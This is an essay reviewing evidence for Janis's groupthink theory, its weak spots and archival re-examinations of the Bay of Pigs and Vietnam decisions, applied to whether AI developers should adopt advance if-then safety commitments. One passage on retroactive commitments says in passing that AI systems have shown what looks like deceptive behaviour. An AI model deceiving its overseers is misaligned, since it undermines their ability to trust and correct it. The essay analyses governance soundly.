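# Groupthink under external threat: the evidence, and what it supports for advance commitments by AI developers

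## What Janis claimed and how it bears on advance commitments

Irving Janis, a research psychologist at Yale University, gave the name groupthink to one way that capable people make bad decisions together. They want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. Janis published the idea in a magazine article in 1971 and a book in 1972, which he revised in 1982. He studied American foreign policy, mainly failures such as the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, the unreadiness at Pearl Harbor, and the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Janis meant a particular chain of causes and effects, though in everyday speech the word now means little more than conformity. In later versions of his theory, pressure from outside the group comes near the start of that chain.

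Outside pressure also connects the theory to artificial intelligence. The leaders of a company that builds advanced AI systems can adopt precommitments, which are rules that limit what they may decide later, such as a safety condition that a model must meet before release. One common-sense argument for precommitments is that people make worse decisions when a rival is catching up with them. Janis's theory seems to give that argument some scientific support, but whether it does depends on which links in his chain researchers have confirmed.

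### From a Yale seminar to a model

Janis had been reading about the Bay of Pigs while he taught a seminar on the psychology of small groups. As Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink* tells it, he found himself suggesting in class that President Kennedy's advisers had behaved much like the ordinary citizens in the groups he studied, who slid into seeking concurrence whenever a feeling of "we" ran high. He modelled the word on "doublethink" in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and he wanted the insult. (The journalist William H. Whyte had already used "groupthink" in *Fortune* in 1952, for a conformity that people openly defend as right and good. Janis did not cite him.)

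The main principle of *Groupthink*, Janis's 1971 article for *Psychology Today*, is that the more amiability and esprit de corps among the members of a policy-making group, the greater the danger that groupthink will replace independent critical thinking. Janis granted that close groups might be expected to be franker, because people who feel accepted have less reason to worry that the group will punish them for objecting. But he argued that as this fear shrinks, another kind of conformity grows. Members feel an inner compulsion not to create disunity, so they come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes.

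Janis also acknowledged that not every cohesive group suffers from groupthink. He thought a group with defined roles and a tradition of critical inquiry probably makes better decisions than any one member would alone. In his account, the problem arises when people work closely together, share the same values and face a crisis.

In 1977 Janis and Leon Mann tied groupthink to a theory of individual stress. A person who faces a grave choice with no good option may stop searching, distort warnings and rationalise, a reaction they called "defensive avoidance". On this account, groupthink is the same reaction in a group. The 1982 edition of Janis's book contains the model's fullest list of causes, and he was still recommending remedies for groupthink in *Crucial Decisions* (1989).

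### The chain, link by link

Janis's groupthink model has five stages: antecedents, concurrence-seeking, symptoms, decision defects and a poor outcome. The management scholars Aldag and Fuller (1993) laid them out in their critical review, *Beyond Fiasco*.

Janis's seven antecedents of groupthink are cohesion, four structural faults, and two conditions that make up what he called the provocative situation.

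- Cohesion: whatever holds the members in the group. Janis thought a moderate to high level necessary for groupthink but not sufficient.
- Insulation: the group works out of reach of outside advice.
- Promotional leadership: no tradition of impartiality restrains the leader from pushing a favoured option.
- No methodical procedure: the group has no norm for how to search for options and weigh them.
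- Homogeneity: members share a social background and an ideology.
- External threat: high stress from a threat of loss, together with low hope of finding a better solution than the leader's.
- Temporary low self-esteem: the members have recently failed, or find the task too hard, or see no option that is morally acceptable.

These conditions feed concurrence-seeking, the pressure towards agreement at the centre of the model. Nobody observes it directly. *Groupthink Theory*, a summary of Janis's 1982 chart, lists two sets of observable consequences, and an investigator has to infer the pressure from those. The first set is the eight symptoms:

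- An illusion of invulnerability, which makes members over-optimistic and ready to take extraordinary risks. When Admiral Kimmel's intelligence chief at Pearl Harbor told him that the Navy had lost radio contact with the Japanese carriers, Kimmel joked about it.
- Collective rationalisation: members explain warnings away.
- Belief in the group's inherent morality, so that ethical questions never reach the table.
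- Stereotypes of opponents as too evil to negotiate with, or too weak or stupid to matter.
- Pressure on any member who voices a doubt.
- Self-censorship by members who have doubts and play them down.
- An illusion of unanimity, because everyone takes silence for consent.
- Mindguards: members who appoint themselves to keep unwelcome information from the leader and the rest.

The second set is the seven decision defects, which are faults in procedure that an observer with good minutes could check:

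- The group surveys few alternatives, often only two.
- It does not survey its objectives fully.
- It fails to re-examine the preferred choice when new risks come to light.
- It fails to go back to options that it rejected early.
- It makes little attempt to get information from experts.
- It attends to facts that favour its policy and ignores the others.
- It makes no contingency plans.

The 1971 article lists six of these defects; the one concerning the survey of objectives came later. In Janis's account, the defects make success unlikely but not impossible. Since a group with every defect may get lucky and a careful one may still fail, a disaster alone is not enough to diagnose groupthink. Janis contrasted groupthink with vigilant decision making, in which a group searches widely and reconsiders what it has rejected. His models of it were the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis.

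### Where external threat comes in

Janis's 1971 article mentions a crisis that puts everyone under intense stress, but stress was not yet on his formal list of causes. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a research review by the psychologist Esser (1998), counts four antecedents in Janis's 1972 book: cohesion, insulation, biased leadership and poor procedure. Janis added homogeneity and high stress from external threats after studying the Watergate cover-up. He added low self-esteem last, though he had not seen it in Watergate. This dating is slightly uncertain because Aldag and Fuller credit their diagram, which includes external threat, to Janis and Mann's 1977 book. Either Janis added external threat earlier than Esser reports, or Aldag and Fuller updated the diagram.

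Janis listed threat together with low hope of finding a better solution than the one the leader already favours. A leadership team that is under attack but believes a better plan may exist therefore does not meet his condition. Nor does every crisis count as a threat. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues point out in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992) that Janis defined threat as a potential loss of self-esteem and a fear of failure or defeat. The usual task in a psychology laboratory, a hard puzzle with a deadline, gives participants almost nothing of their own to lose.

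Janis argued that threat pushes people towards agreement because group members under strain support each other emotionally. An illusion of invulnerability eases their anxiety about a risk, a belief in the group's morality spares them shame, and contempt for the enemy restores their pride. He allowed that this support helps people keep acting. But it also means that a member who raises a serious doubt takes comfort away from everyone else.

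It is also reasonable to guess that threat improves a group's decisions. Turner and colleagues expected the kind of threat they used in their experiments to do so when it acted alone, because people with something at stake try harder. The disputed claim is therefore only about how threat affects a group that is already cohesive, and perhaps also badly led and isolated.

### Why the model is hard to test

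Cohesion is the worst problem. Janis's 1982 definition covers two things, the wish for the rewards of a pleasant group atmosphere and the wish for the rewards of membership in a prestigious group. Experimenters have tried to produce cohesion by grouping friends together, telling strangers that their personalities matched, offering a prize to the best group, and giving members a group label to wear. One analyst of the Nixon White House argued that loyalty to the president and a longing to belong held his men together, though they didn't much like one another. So when an experiment with well-matched strangers finds no effect, a defender of Janis can always reply that it didn't create the right kind of cohesion. Steiner, another critic, suggested in 1982 that cohesion might be a result of groupthink rather than a cause.

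Janis also specified the links between stages loosely. Longley and Pruitt complained in 1980 that half the symptoms had no connection with concurrence-seeking, and a McGraw Hill textbook quotes them as saying that a theory should not be "a grab-bag of phenomena". One link is too easy to confirm. Aldag and Fuller observe that a leader who presses one option and closes off discussion will produce a short list of alternatives almost by definition, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence about group psychology.

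Groupthink is also hard to measure. Most of its symptoms are private feelings or acts that outsiders cannot see, so researchers have to ask the members. Esser describes a study of 284 people who filled in a commercial questionnaire with five items for each of the eight symptoms. Alpha, the usual statistic for whether the items on a scale move together, has a maximum of 1, and researchers look for about 0.7. The questionnaire as a whole reached 0.70, but the scales for individual symptoms ranged from 0.02 to 0.46. The questionnaire therefore measured something general but could not be used to tell Janis's symptoms apart.

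Janis's theory is also hard to test because it has so many variables. Its seven antecedents, each either present or absent, make 128 combinations, and an experiment needs several whole groups for each combination it tests. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years and gave the number of variables as one reason there were so few.

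Behind all this lies a question that Janis never settled: how do the antecedents combine? Turner and colleagues distinguish three readings. On the strict interpretation, groupthink appears only when all the antecedents are present together. On the additive reading, each further antecedent makes the decision somewhat worse. On the liberal reading, the result depends on the particular combination, and some antecedents may do good when they occur alone. For a test that varies only cohesion and threat, the readings give different predictions about the quality of decisions:

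| Group | Strict | Additive | Liberal, as Turner and colleagues work it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cohesion, high threat | Poor | Worst | Poor, if Janis is right; little earlier evidence |
| High cohesion, low threat | Not impaired | In between | Perhaps better: cohesive groups reach their goals more often |
| Low cohesion, high threat | Not impaired | In between | Perhaps better: threat motivates |
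| Low cohesion, low threat | Not impaired | Best | Perhaps poor: nothing spurs the group on, and members may merely bargain |

The three readings differ most in the bottom row. The liberal reading is the most flexible, so it can fit nearly any pattern of results unless a researcher writes down its predictions beforehand, as Turner and colleagues did.

Janis set a strict standard for what counts as a case of groupthink. In 1989 he wrote that a few symptoms were not enough and that "it is necessary to see if practically all the symptoms were manifested". The investigator also had to find the antecedent conditions and the defects. Aldag and Fuller call this the strong interpretation and judge the theory by it. They ask what any weaker version contains that is specific to groupthink, since pressure to agree occurs in most decision-making groups. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, later added that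 if the word means only excessive concurrence-seeking, the danger was known long before Janis, for instance from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s.

Esser is more lenient and thinks it reasonable to treat groupthink as a syndrome, which is easier to identify when more of its elements are present. He points out that some symptoms cannot apply to every group, since a group without an enemy has nobody to stereotype. That seems a fair approach to diagnosis, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Anyone who cites "groupthink" as a reason for a policy should say which version they mean.

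### The argument for precommitment

In AI policy the best-known form of precommitment is the if-then commitment, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presented as an emerging framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a model has some dangerous capability, then certain protections must be in place, or else development or release stops. There are several reasons to want such rules, public accountability among them. The reason that draws on Janis needs four premises:

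1. The leaders of an AI developer will decide as a cohesive, insulated group under threat from rivals.
2. Those conditions damage a group's judgment.
3. The damage affects decisions to train or release a model.
4. A rule set earlier would be wiser than the decision the leaders would make under pressure, and it would hold when the pressure came.

If all four are true, the leaders have a reason to bind themselves now. They call for quite different kinds of evidence.

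Premise 1 is a claim about the people who make decisions at a handful of companies, so experiments on students cannot establish it. The relevant evidence is testimony, internal messages, board records and the accounts of people who have left. Without that evidence, the premise is an assumption, and it combines more than one, since a team can be under threat and bitterly divided. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, an essay on how decisions about powerful AI ought to be made, Saunders gives a reason why insulation might arise: at some point, consulting more widely takes too much time or risks a leak to enemies. He adds that the fear of leaks should not trump everything. This is an argument about incentives rather than an observation of any leadership team. Premise 1 also has to include Janis's condition of low hope, because rivals are a threat in his sense only if the leaders also see little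 prospect of a better course than the one their chief executive prefers.

The groupthink research bears on premise 2, through experiments that vary the antecedents and systematic comparisons of good and bad historical decisions. How much must be shown depends on how the theory is interpreted. Under the strict interpretation, we can infer harm only if premise 1 establishes every antecedent, including poor procedure and low self-esteem. Under the additive interpretation, a partial match is enough to infer some harm. Under the liberal interpretation, we can infer nothing until someone has studied the particular combination of antecedents present.

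The third premise is about whether the theory transfers to AI developers. Janis thought groupthink might well appear in business and industry, though he had studied only government. Aldag insists that Janis claimed the theory only for extremely stressful, "hot" decisions. A decision to release a model may be hot when a competitor has just acted, and routine in another month. Records of such decisions would provide direct evidence, and studies of real management teams in a crisis are the next best source. Groupthink must also make the decision itself worse, since a group may discuss fewer options and still pick the one it would have picked anyway. Until there is evidence of this kind, premise 3 is an assumption, like premise 1.

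The first of Premise 4's two claims is less obvious than it looks, because people who write a rule early know less. In a later piece, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described companies' if-then commitments as often vague, short on justification and openly exploratory, something to try out and then correct. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the other side and proposes that developers act on the rules they would have written a few years ago. A rule from 2020 might have required a pause once AI systems showed what looks like deceptive behaviour. Systems have since done that or come close, so the post concludes that developers should pause. Whether the earlier or later judgment is better depends on why people's standards changed in the meantime. The later one is better if they learned that the old threshold was badly placed, but the earlier one is better if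 competition pushed them to relax their standards. Evidence on this would compare early rules with what independent experts later thought right.

A rule written in advance can be wiser than a later decision only if the conditions that damage judgment were weaker when the leaders wrote it. Threat from rivals may well rise over time. But a domineering chief executive, a like-minded team and a lack of procedure are probably there from the start, and would affect the rule as much as any later decision. So the case for binding in advance depends heavily on the threat part of Janis's model. If the harm comes mainly from leadership and structure, the natural remedy is to change how the group deliberates. Janis himself recommended this, through impartial leaders, outside experts and a second meeting for residual doubts.

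Janis also noticed that one of the most common norms in his groups was loyalty to policies the group had already committed itself to, even when those policies were plainly working out badly. This complicates the case for advance commitments, because a binding rule is such a policy. He suspected that the checklist President Johnson's advisers used to choose bombing targets, which had civilian casualties as one item, helped them feel morally justified, though he admitted the evidence was scant. A release checklist could likewise help AI developers feel justified in releasing a model.

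The second claim in premise 4 is that the rule would hold. That depends on who can change the rule, who would notice a breach and what consequences a breach would have, and it has little to do with the psychology of small groups. The evidence for the claim is what developers have done when one of their own rules stood in the way of a release they wanted.

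## The Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions after the archives opened

Janis inferred his theory from a handful of historical decisions, which he studied through the memoirs and journalism available by about 1970 and, for Vietnam, the leaked Pentagon Papers. The American government has since released many of its internal records on both the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. If the meetings didn't go as Janis described, his theory loses some of its original evidence.

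### How Kennedy came to approve the landing

President Eisenhower authorised a covert programme against Fidel Castro in 1960, with a proposed budget of $4.4 million. By the time of the Bay of Pigs invasion, this had grown to $45 million, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a Washington research group that posted records for the 65th anniversary. John F. Kennedy inherited a small army of Cuban exiles that the CIA was training in Guatemala. The day before he left office, Eisenhower urged Kennedy to speed the project up.

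Kennedy heard doubts almost at once. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a digest of the official documents, the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff warned Defense Secretary Robert McNamara on 27 January 1961 that the CIA's plan did not assure success and lacked detailed planning for what would follow. The next day Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that open military action without the support of other countries in the Americas carried grave political dangers. On 3 February the chiefs gave the plan, then for a landing near the town of Trinidad, "a fair chance of ultimate success" if significant local support appeared within two days. They added that officials should keep evaluating that support until the decision to go ahead.

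Kennedy found the Trinidad plan more palatable because the exiles could slip into the Escambray mountains and join the guerrillas there if the landing failed. But on 11 March he refused to endorse it because the American role would be too visible. Four days later the CIA proposed landing at the Bay of Pigs, a thinly populated swamp about 100 miles west of Trinidad. It had an airstrip, so air support could seem to come from within Cuba. The chiefs called the new plan feasible but thought Trinidad better, partly because few Cubans could reach the swamp to help.

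Moving the landing to the Bay of Pigs also meant the invaders could no longer escape to the mountains and fight as guerrillas. On 29 March Kennedy asked whether the men could still slip away into the countryside, and Richard Bissell, the CIA official who led the project, answered that the whole force would have to withdraw. Yet General Maxwell Taylor's official inquiry concluded that belief in the guerrilla option had greatly influenced Kennedy and his senior officials. Either they didn't take in Bissell's answer or someone later gave them a different impression.

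Janis saw groupthink in the meetings of these weeks. In his account, Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, but he let CIA officials rebut each doubt immediately and never asked whether others shared it. Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright, an opponent of the plan, to speak to the group, but moved to the next item without asking for reactions. When he polled his advisers, he passed over his aide Arthur Schlesinger, who he knew had serious misgivings. Schlesinger later reproached himself for raising only a few timid questions in the cabinet room, and Janis took this reticence as self-censorship.

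Janis also named two mindguards. One was the president's brother Robert, who took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him that the president had made up his mind and that everyone should now help. The other was Rusk, who did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group, including his under secretary, Chester Bowles.

On 13 April a telegram from Colonel Jack Hawkins, the operation's paramilitary chief, largely settled Kennedy's remaining doubts. Hawkins reported that the brigade's leaders were very confident and that he was too. Two days later exile pilots bombed Cuban airfields but destroyed only part of Castro's air force. On 16 April Kennedy, on Rusk's advice, put off the second strike until planes could fly from the airstrip at the beach. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, telephoned the news to the CIA at 9.30 that night, according to a CIA memorandum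 of 31 May 1961. Bissell and the agency's deputy director, General Cabell, protested. Rusk offered to let them speak to the president, but they saw no point in doing so. The next day Castro's remaining planes sank two of the brigade's ships, and by the 19th its men were out of ammunition.

Groupthink explains the cancelled strike poorly, because a few men made the decision largely by telephone. Janis's account does offer a possible background. He argued that Kennedy's advisers stereotyped Castro's air force as so feeble that obsolete bombers could destroy it in one surprise attack. People who believed that might not have thought a second strike mattered much.

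### Johnson's Tuesday lunches

Janis's Vietnam case concerns the men who met President Lyndon Johnson for lunch on Tuesdays while he escalated the war between 1964 and 1967. Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in early 1965 and approved a large increase in ground troops that July.

Janis relied heavily on James Thomson, a historian who had served in the State Department and the White House. Before the bombing began, some policy-makers predicted that six weeks of air strikes would get the North Vietnamese to negotiate. When someone asked what would happen if they didn't, the answer was that another four weeks would be enough. After each later setback, the group agreed that slightly more effort would prove it right. Janis classed this as collective rationalisation.

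Thomson also described how the group "domesticated" its doubters. A dissenter could stay, and even feel at home, if he kept his doubts from outsiders and didn't challenge the group's fundamental assumptions. Johnson used to greet his aide Bill Moyers as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Moyers recalled a quiet confidence that the other side would back down at the critical moment, which Janis counted as an illusion of invulnerability.

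The best-known doubter was George Ball, under secretary of state, who argued against escalation in long memoranda and, in July 1965, to Johnson in person. Janis's defenders can call Ball domesticated too. But Johnson heard the case for getting out before he decided against it, which counts against any theory that groups fail mainly because nobody makes the opposing case.

### Kramer's re-examination

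In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, the organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examined both decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and participants' memoirs that Janis had lacked. He concluded that much of the new evidence does not support Janis's description. He argued that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis had thought, and that the way each president construed his options mattered more. In his view, Kennedy and Johnson judged the alternatives mainly by their political consequences, and wanted above all to avoid damage to their reputations and political losses they regarded as unacceptable. Kramer allows that both decisions may have been seriously flawed, but attributes the flaws to political psychology rather than small-group dynamics.

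The documents on the Bay of Pigs make it possible to check several of Janis's statements directly, and some of them are wrong.

Janis wrote that Kennedy's group assumed it could keep American responsibility secret and failed to consider that the invasion might provoke worldwide revulsion. But in a February 1961 memorandum, Schlesinger warned Kennedy that the world would attribute any action to the United States, however well disguised, and predicted protest and sabotage across Latin America, Europe, Asia and Africa. Kennedy seems to have accepted at least the first point. According to notes by General David Gray, an officer on the Joint Chiefs' staff, Kennedy wanted to make American denials more plausible but recognised that others would accuse the United States anyway. The State Department quotes these notes in its *Editorial Note* on the meeting of 6 April.

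Janis also wrote that none of Kennedy's advisers questioned the CIA's assumptions about Castro's weakness, but they did question the chances of an uprising. The A-Mark Foundation's online chronology records that on 7 February officials from the State and Defense Departments, the White House and the CIA discussed whether a popular revolt was likely and could not agree on what to recommend. According to another entry, Bundy wrote to Kennedy about the split the next day, describing the CIA and Defense as "quite enthusiastic" and State as much cooler. Janis's claim may still hold for Castro's air force, since the official summary mentions no adviser who challenged the CIA on that.

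Rusk also fits the role of mindguard poorly. In February he argued against Bissell at the White House and asked for delay. According to Gray's notes on the meeting of 4 April, Rusk opposed the plan alongside Fulbright, while McNamara and two other officials, Adolf Berle and Thomas Mann, approved it. The State Department's summary omits Rusk's objection and lists every adviser except Fulbright as in favour. On 6 April Kennedy asked Rusk for his view, and Rusk answered that the plan was as good as could be devised, which isn't quite an endorsement. Gray wrote up his notes on 9 May, three weeks after the defeat, so they should be read with some caution, although he had no obvious reason to flatter Rusk.

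Schlesinger's memos look milder than the objections Janis describes. Kennedy asked for his opinion after the meeting of 4 April. Schlesinger replied the next day that he opposed the landing, but he judged that its risks only "slightly outweigh" those of calling it off. He preferred to keep infiltrating exiles quietly. Five days later he was advising Kennedy on how to survive the consequences. He wrote that subordinates should tell any necessary lies, and he saw merit in Rusk's suggestion that the final decision be made by someone else, who could later take the blame.

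The same papers contain good evidence for Kramer's alternative. The State Department's summary describes a president who wanted Castro gone and wanted to avoid both the embarrassment of disbanding the exiles and the accusation that he had thrown away perhaps the last good chance to save Cuba from communism. According to the A-Mark Foundation's chronology, Berle drew Rusk's attention in February to a CIA paper suggesting that dismantling the operation might cause "explosions" in three or four Central American countries. In March Bissell argued that the CIA could not hold the force together beyond early April. At least two people recognised the pressure to go ahead. In a 31 March memorandum, reprinted by the schools programme Teaching American History in Maryland, Bowles told Rusk that they should not proceed "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop". Schlesinger made almost the same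 point to Kennedy on 5 April.

A third explanation, that the CIA gave Kennedy bad information, fits neither Janis nor Kramer very well. Lyman Kirkpatrick, the agency's inspector general, spent almost six months on a secret post-mortem. According to the National Security Archive, he found that the CIA had no intelligence that significant numbers of Cubans could or would join the invaders, and that its officials misled the White House into thinking success was still likely. Others who had worked on the operation disagreed. Bissell's office wrote a rebuttal and Hawkins blamed the cancelled air strikes, while the CIA's later official history blames the demand for deniability. Most of these people were defending their own part in a disaster. But if Kirkpatrick was right, even a completely frank group would have based its discussion on false information.

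Janis also could not have known that Bissell had authorised a plot to have the Mafia kill Castro before the invasion. Perhaps Bissell was confident for a reason he could not share with the meeting, though that is conjecture.

The new testimony on Vietnam also supports Kramer's view. Richard Goodwin, a speechwriter for both presidents, remembered Johnson as feeling trapped and helpless, though he could still have fought on, withdrawn or looked for a compromise. This is very different from an illusion of invulnerability, although Moyers was describing the advisers and Goodwin the president. *No Good Choices*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, connects the war to the Great Society, Johnson's programme of domestic reform. If Johnson expected a retreat in Vietnam to lose him votes in Congress for that programme, he had a strong reason to escalate regardless of the mood at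 lunch with his advisers.

Late testimony may also be unreliable. In *Lessons in Disaster*, Goldstein (2009) describes working with Bundy on his path to war as late as 1996, three decades after the events. VanDeMark (2018) writes in *The Burden of Regret* that the war's principal decision-makers wrestled with regret for the rest of their lives. Such regret may lead a former official to blame the president's politics rather than his own silence, or to confess to silence when he had actually agreed.

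### A contest in toughness

In 1974, the social psychologist Bertram Raven attributed the Nixon group's cohesion to loyalty rather than friendship. As Esser recounts, Janis replied in 1982 that Raven had counted the wrong people by including twelve men. Janis held that the group that mattered was Nixon, Haldeman, Ehrlichman, Dean and Colson, and that Dean was on good terms with Haldeman and Ehrlichman when they made the crucial decisions to cover up the Watergate burglary. Neither side seems likely to be proved wrong while each chooses whom to count.

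Raven (1998), in *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered*, compared Nixon's group with Kennedy's and suggested that both had a "runaway norm", in which members escalated by trying to outdo one another in extreme and unrestrained action against an enemy. This mechanism differs from the pursuit of harmony because a member fits in by going further than the last speaker, and a moderate looks weak. Raven also raised what he called a frightening possibility, that the Nixon group came close to succeeding. If so, studies that look only at fiascos will miss some of the worst groups.

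The runaway norm is a poor fit for Kennedy's group in the weeks before the landing. Kennedy kept scaling down whatever could be traced to the United States. He moved the landing to nighttime, ordered the planners to limit air strikes to essential targets, and asked more than once about infiltrating small units instead. His advisers argued mostly about political risks.

Janis's account fits much better after the Bay of Pigs defeat. Bowles described the cabinet meeting of 20 April as "almost savage", with everyone jumping on everyone else. Two days later, by his account, Robert Kennedy was "slamming into" anyone who suggested going slowly, and the talk was of ways to harass Castro. Bowles had opposed the invasion and was not a neutral witness, but his notes are unusually direct evidence of how a real leadership group behaved just after the kind of humiliation Janis counted as a threat. Moderates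 were certainly under pressure, though the atmosphere was not cosy.

### Can Janis and Kramer both be right?

Janis and Kramer to some extent answer different questions, and their explanations are easily compatible. Kramer explains why a president wanted to go ahead, while Janis explains why able advisers let weak assumptions stand. A president with strong political reasons to act will tend to press for action, and his advisers will notice. Turner and Pratkanis read Kramer roughly this way, as suggesting that wanting to keep political power may itself produce groupthink.

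That defence weakens Janis's theory, though. If the president's ambition is the main explanation, cohesion explains very little, which leaves only a claim about leaders who make their wishes known. Johnson's despair raises a similar difficulty. The 1982 model can account for it, because low hope of a better solution is one of its antecedents. But then Moyers's memory of confidence and Goodwin's memory of helplessness both support the theory, and it's not clear what Johnson could have felt that would count against it.

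Janis and Kramer disagree about whether a franker discussion would have changed the outcome. Janis thought the warnings Rusk held back might have jolted the group, though perhaps not Kennedy himself. Kramer's account gives less reason to expect this, since Kennedy had heard the main objections and worried more about the political damage from calling off the invasion. The Hawkins telegram counts against the strongest version of Kramer's view. Kennedy wanted reassurance about the brigade's chances, presumably because a failed invasion would hurt him too, so an honest estimate might have changed his decision even if his reasons were wholly political.

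The doubters' reasons for going quiet are less clear. Schlesinger knew he disagreed, and a later reanalysis found that members in these two cases complied in public without being persuaded, whereas groupthink in Janis's sense should have left them believing in the plan. They may have been protecting the group's unity, as Janis supposed, or deferring to a president who had decided.

To distinguish deference to Kennedy from groupthink, a historian would want to know when each adviser learned what he wanted, whether the doubts stopped then, and how the advisers talked when he was out of the room. Advisers who argue freely with each other but fall silent in front of the president are deferring to him, whereas those who are candid with him alone but quiet among their colleagues are behaving more as Janis described. Notes made at the time about why someone kept quiet would be even more useful,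 since memoirs are written with hindsight.

On this test the Bay of Pigs evidence is mixed:

- Schlesinger was frank with Kennedy on paper and timid in the cabinet room, which favours Janis. He may also just have felt outranked there.
- Robert Kennedy's warning at the party was a plain appeal to deference. The party was for his wife, whose birthday fell on 11 April, so the warning probably came after Schlesinger had already sent his memoranda.
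- Bissell and Cabell protested to Bundy and Rusk about the air strikes and gave up only when the next step was the president. That looks like deference.
- The Joint Chiefs gave the impression of approving the Bay of Pigs plan despite their reservations, as Taylor's inquiry found. They could have been deferring to Kennedy, or to the CIA, whose operation it was.
- In February Mann told Rusk that if force became necessary, the United States would do far better to use it openly. In April he gave the covert plan his general approval. He may have been going along with the others, or he may have changed his mind, since the CIA had rewritten the plan in between.

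Officials disagreed at the meeting of 7 February, when Kennedy was not in the room, but the meeting took place two months too early to be good evidence of deference.

*The Lines of Control Have Been Cut*, an essay in American Heritage, blames both disasters on Kennedy's dismantling of Eisenhower's formal staff system. In Janis's terms this is a structural fault, the lack of methodical procedure. Kennedy's abolition of the Operations Coordinating Board in February 1961 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The board coordinated the carrying out of policies that the president had already approved, according to a State Department note on its abolition, so it would not have been the place to debate the landing. *Beyond Groupthink* (1997), a collection edited by 't Hart, Stern and Sundelius, has a chapter on "newgroup syndrome" in Kennedy's team. On this account, people who have only just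 begun working together don't yet know what they may say, and take their cue from the leader. Kennedy had been president for twelve weeks when the brigade landed, which left little time to build the close fellowship that Janis's theory requires.

Janis still has defenders. In *Decision-Making during Crisis*, a Virginia Tech thesis, Beckner compared three Kennedy administration decisions and found poorer procedure where there was more groupthink. This is modest support, since there are only three cases and the theory's symptoms overlap with bad procedure. The historian Lubna Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls Janis's theory probably the most relevant one for diplomatic history. Her judgment is about the theory's usefulness to historians and doesn't answer Kramer's objection.

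If Kramer's explanation is right, it changes the argument for precommitment more than it weakens it. Janis's remedies for poor deliberation do little for a leader who already knows the objections but fears being blamed for stopping. A condition fixed in advance might help such a leader, whether a president or the head of an AI company, because stopping would then mean following the rule rather than losing one's nerve. The Joint Chiefs came close to proposing such a condition when they asked for a continuous evaluation of local support. But nobody made the landing depend on that evaluation, and Kennedy kept only the option to cancel at his own discretion until 16 April.

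Kennedy did set one firm limit, that American forces would stay out of the battle, but he loosened it under pressure. In the early hours of 19 April, after a White House meeting about the failing invasion, the Joint Chiefs ordered six unmarked Navy jets to cover the brigade for an hour. The jets arrived too late because of a mix-up over time zones.

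## Comparing good and bad government decisions by coding the record

A close study of one failure can't show that the faults it finds caused the failure, because good decisions may have the same faults. Officials surely kept quiet about their doubts before some successful policies too, but few people have looked for such cases. To find out whether a fault matters, researchers have to score successes and failures by the same rules and compare them. Since 1979, a handful of psychologists and political scientists have done this for foreign policy decisions, nearly all of them American. Most of their studies cover fewer than 40 decisions.

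Janis made the earliest comparison himself, contrasting the failures he studied with two successes: the Marshall Plan, under which the Truman administration sent economic aid to Western Europe after the Second World War, and Kennedy's handling of the Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. The missile crisis made the better contrast because almost the same people had approved the Bay of Pigs landing eighteen months earlier. Their intelligence or characters could hardly explain why they did so much better the second time. But Janis chose the cases, read the sources and judged the decisions while he was still working out the theory. Later studies try to separate these tasks.

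### What leaders said in public

In 1979 the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested three of Janis's symptoms of groupthink by analysing public statements by the main decision makers. If Janis was right, leaders affected by groupthink should talk about policy more simplistically than other leaders, praise their own side more and disparage the enemy more. Researchers usually measure the first symptom on a scale of integrative complexity. Speakers score low if they see only one side of a question, and high if they distinguish several considerations and explain how these bear on each other.

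Tetlock compared Janis's groupthink cases of the invasion of North Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam with the Marshall Plan and the missile crisis. Esser writes that Tetlock covered all seven of Janis's cases, but Esser's table lists five. Aldag and Fuller also list five, as do Turner and colleagues. Five is almost certainly right, because one of the seven is the Watergate cover-up, which Janis did not add until 1982, after Tetlock's study.

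Two of the three predictions held. Leaders in the groupthink cases made more simplistic statements and more positive references to the United States and its allies, but they were no more negative about the Communist states. Aldag and Fuller report that Tetlock thought his findings "converge impressively with the conclusions of Janis's intensive case studies". He attributed the failed prediction to his method, because public statements may not reflect what leaders really think of an opponent.

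He may have been right about that, but the same excuse undermines the two results he favoured. Leaders speak in public to win support. A president who has sent troops to Korea has good reason to simplify the issue and praise his allies, even if his advisers debated the decision well, and Kennedy could hardly speak frankly to reporters about a covert landing. All three groupthink cases also involved the use of force, while one of the two comparison cases was an aid programme, so Tetlock may have measured the difference between speeches about war and speeches about other things.

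### Does careful procedure lead to better outcomes?

Janis's chain ends with the claim that decision defects make success less likely. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested that claim on 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973. They scored each crisis for Janis's seven decision defects. Outside experts rated each outcome for its effect on American interests and on the level of international conflict. Crises with more defects tended to have worse outcomes on both measures.

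Using outside experts to rate the outcomes was an improvement because it made it harder to adjust those ratings to fit the procedure scores. But nothing protected the procedure scores from knowledge of the outcomes, since anyone who scores how President Truman or President Kennedy ran a crisis knows how it ended. Janis, one of the paper's three authors, had also been arguing for a link between procedure and outcome since 1972.

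The finding concerns only the link between defects in decision-making and bad outcomes. It has no bearing on whether cohesion or threat causes those defects, and any theory of bad decisions would predict it. A president may fail to make a contingency plan because he is short of time, overconfident, or badly served by his staff, and he will be worse off in each case.

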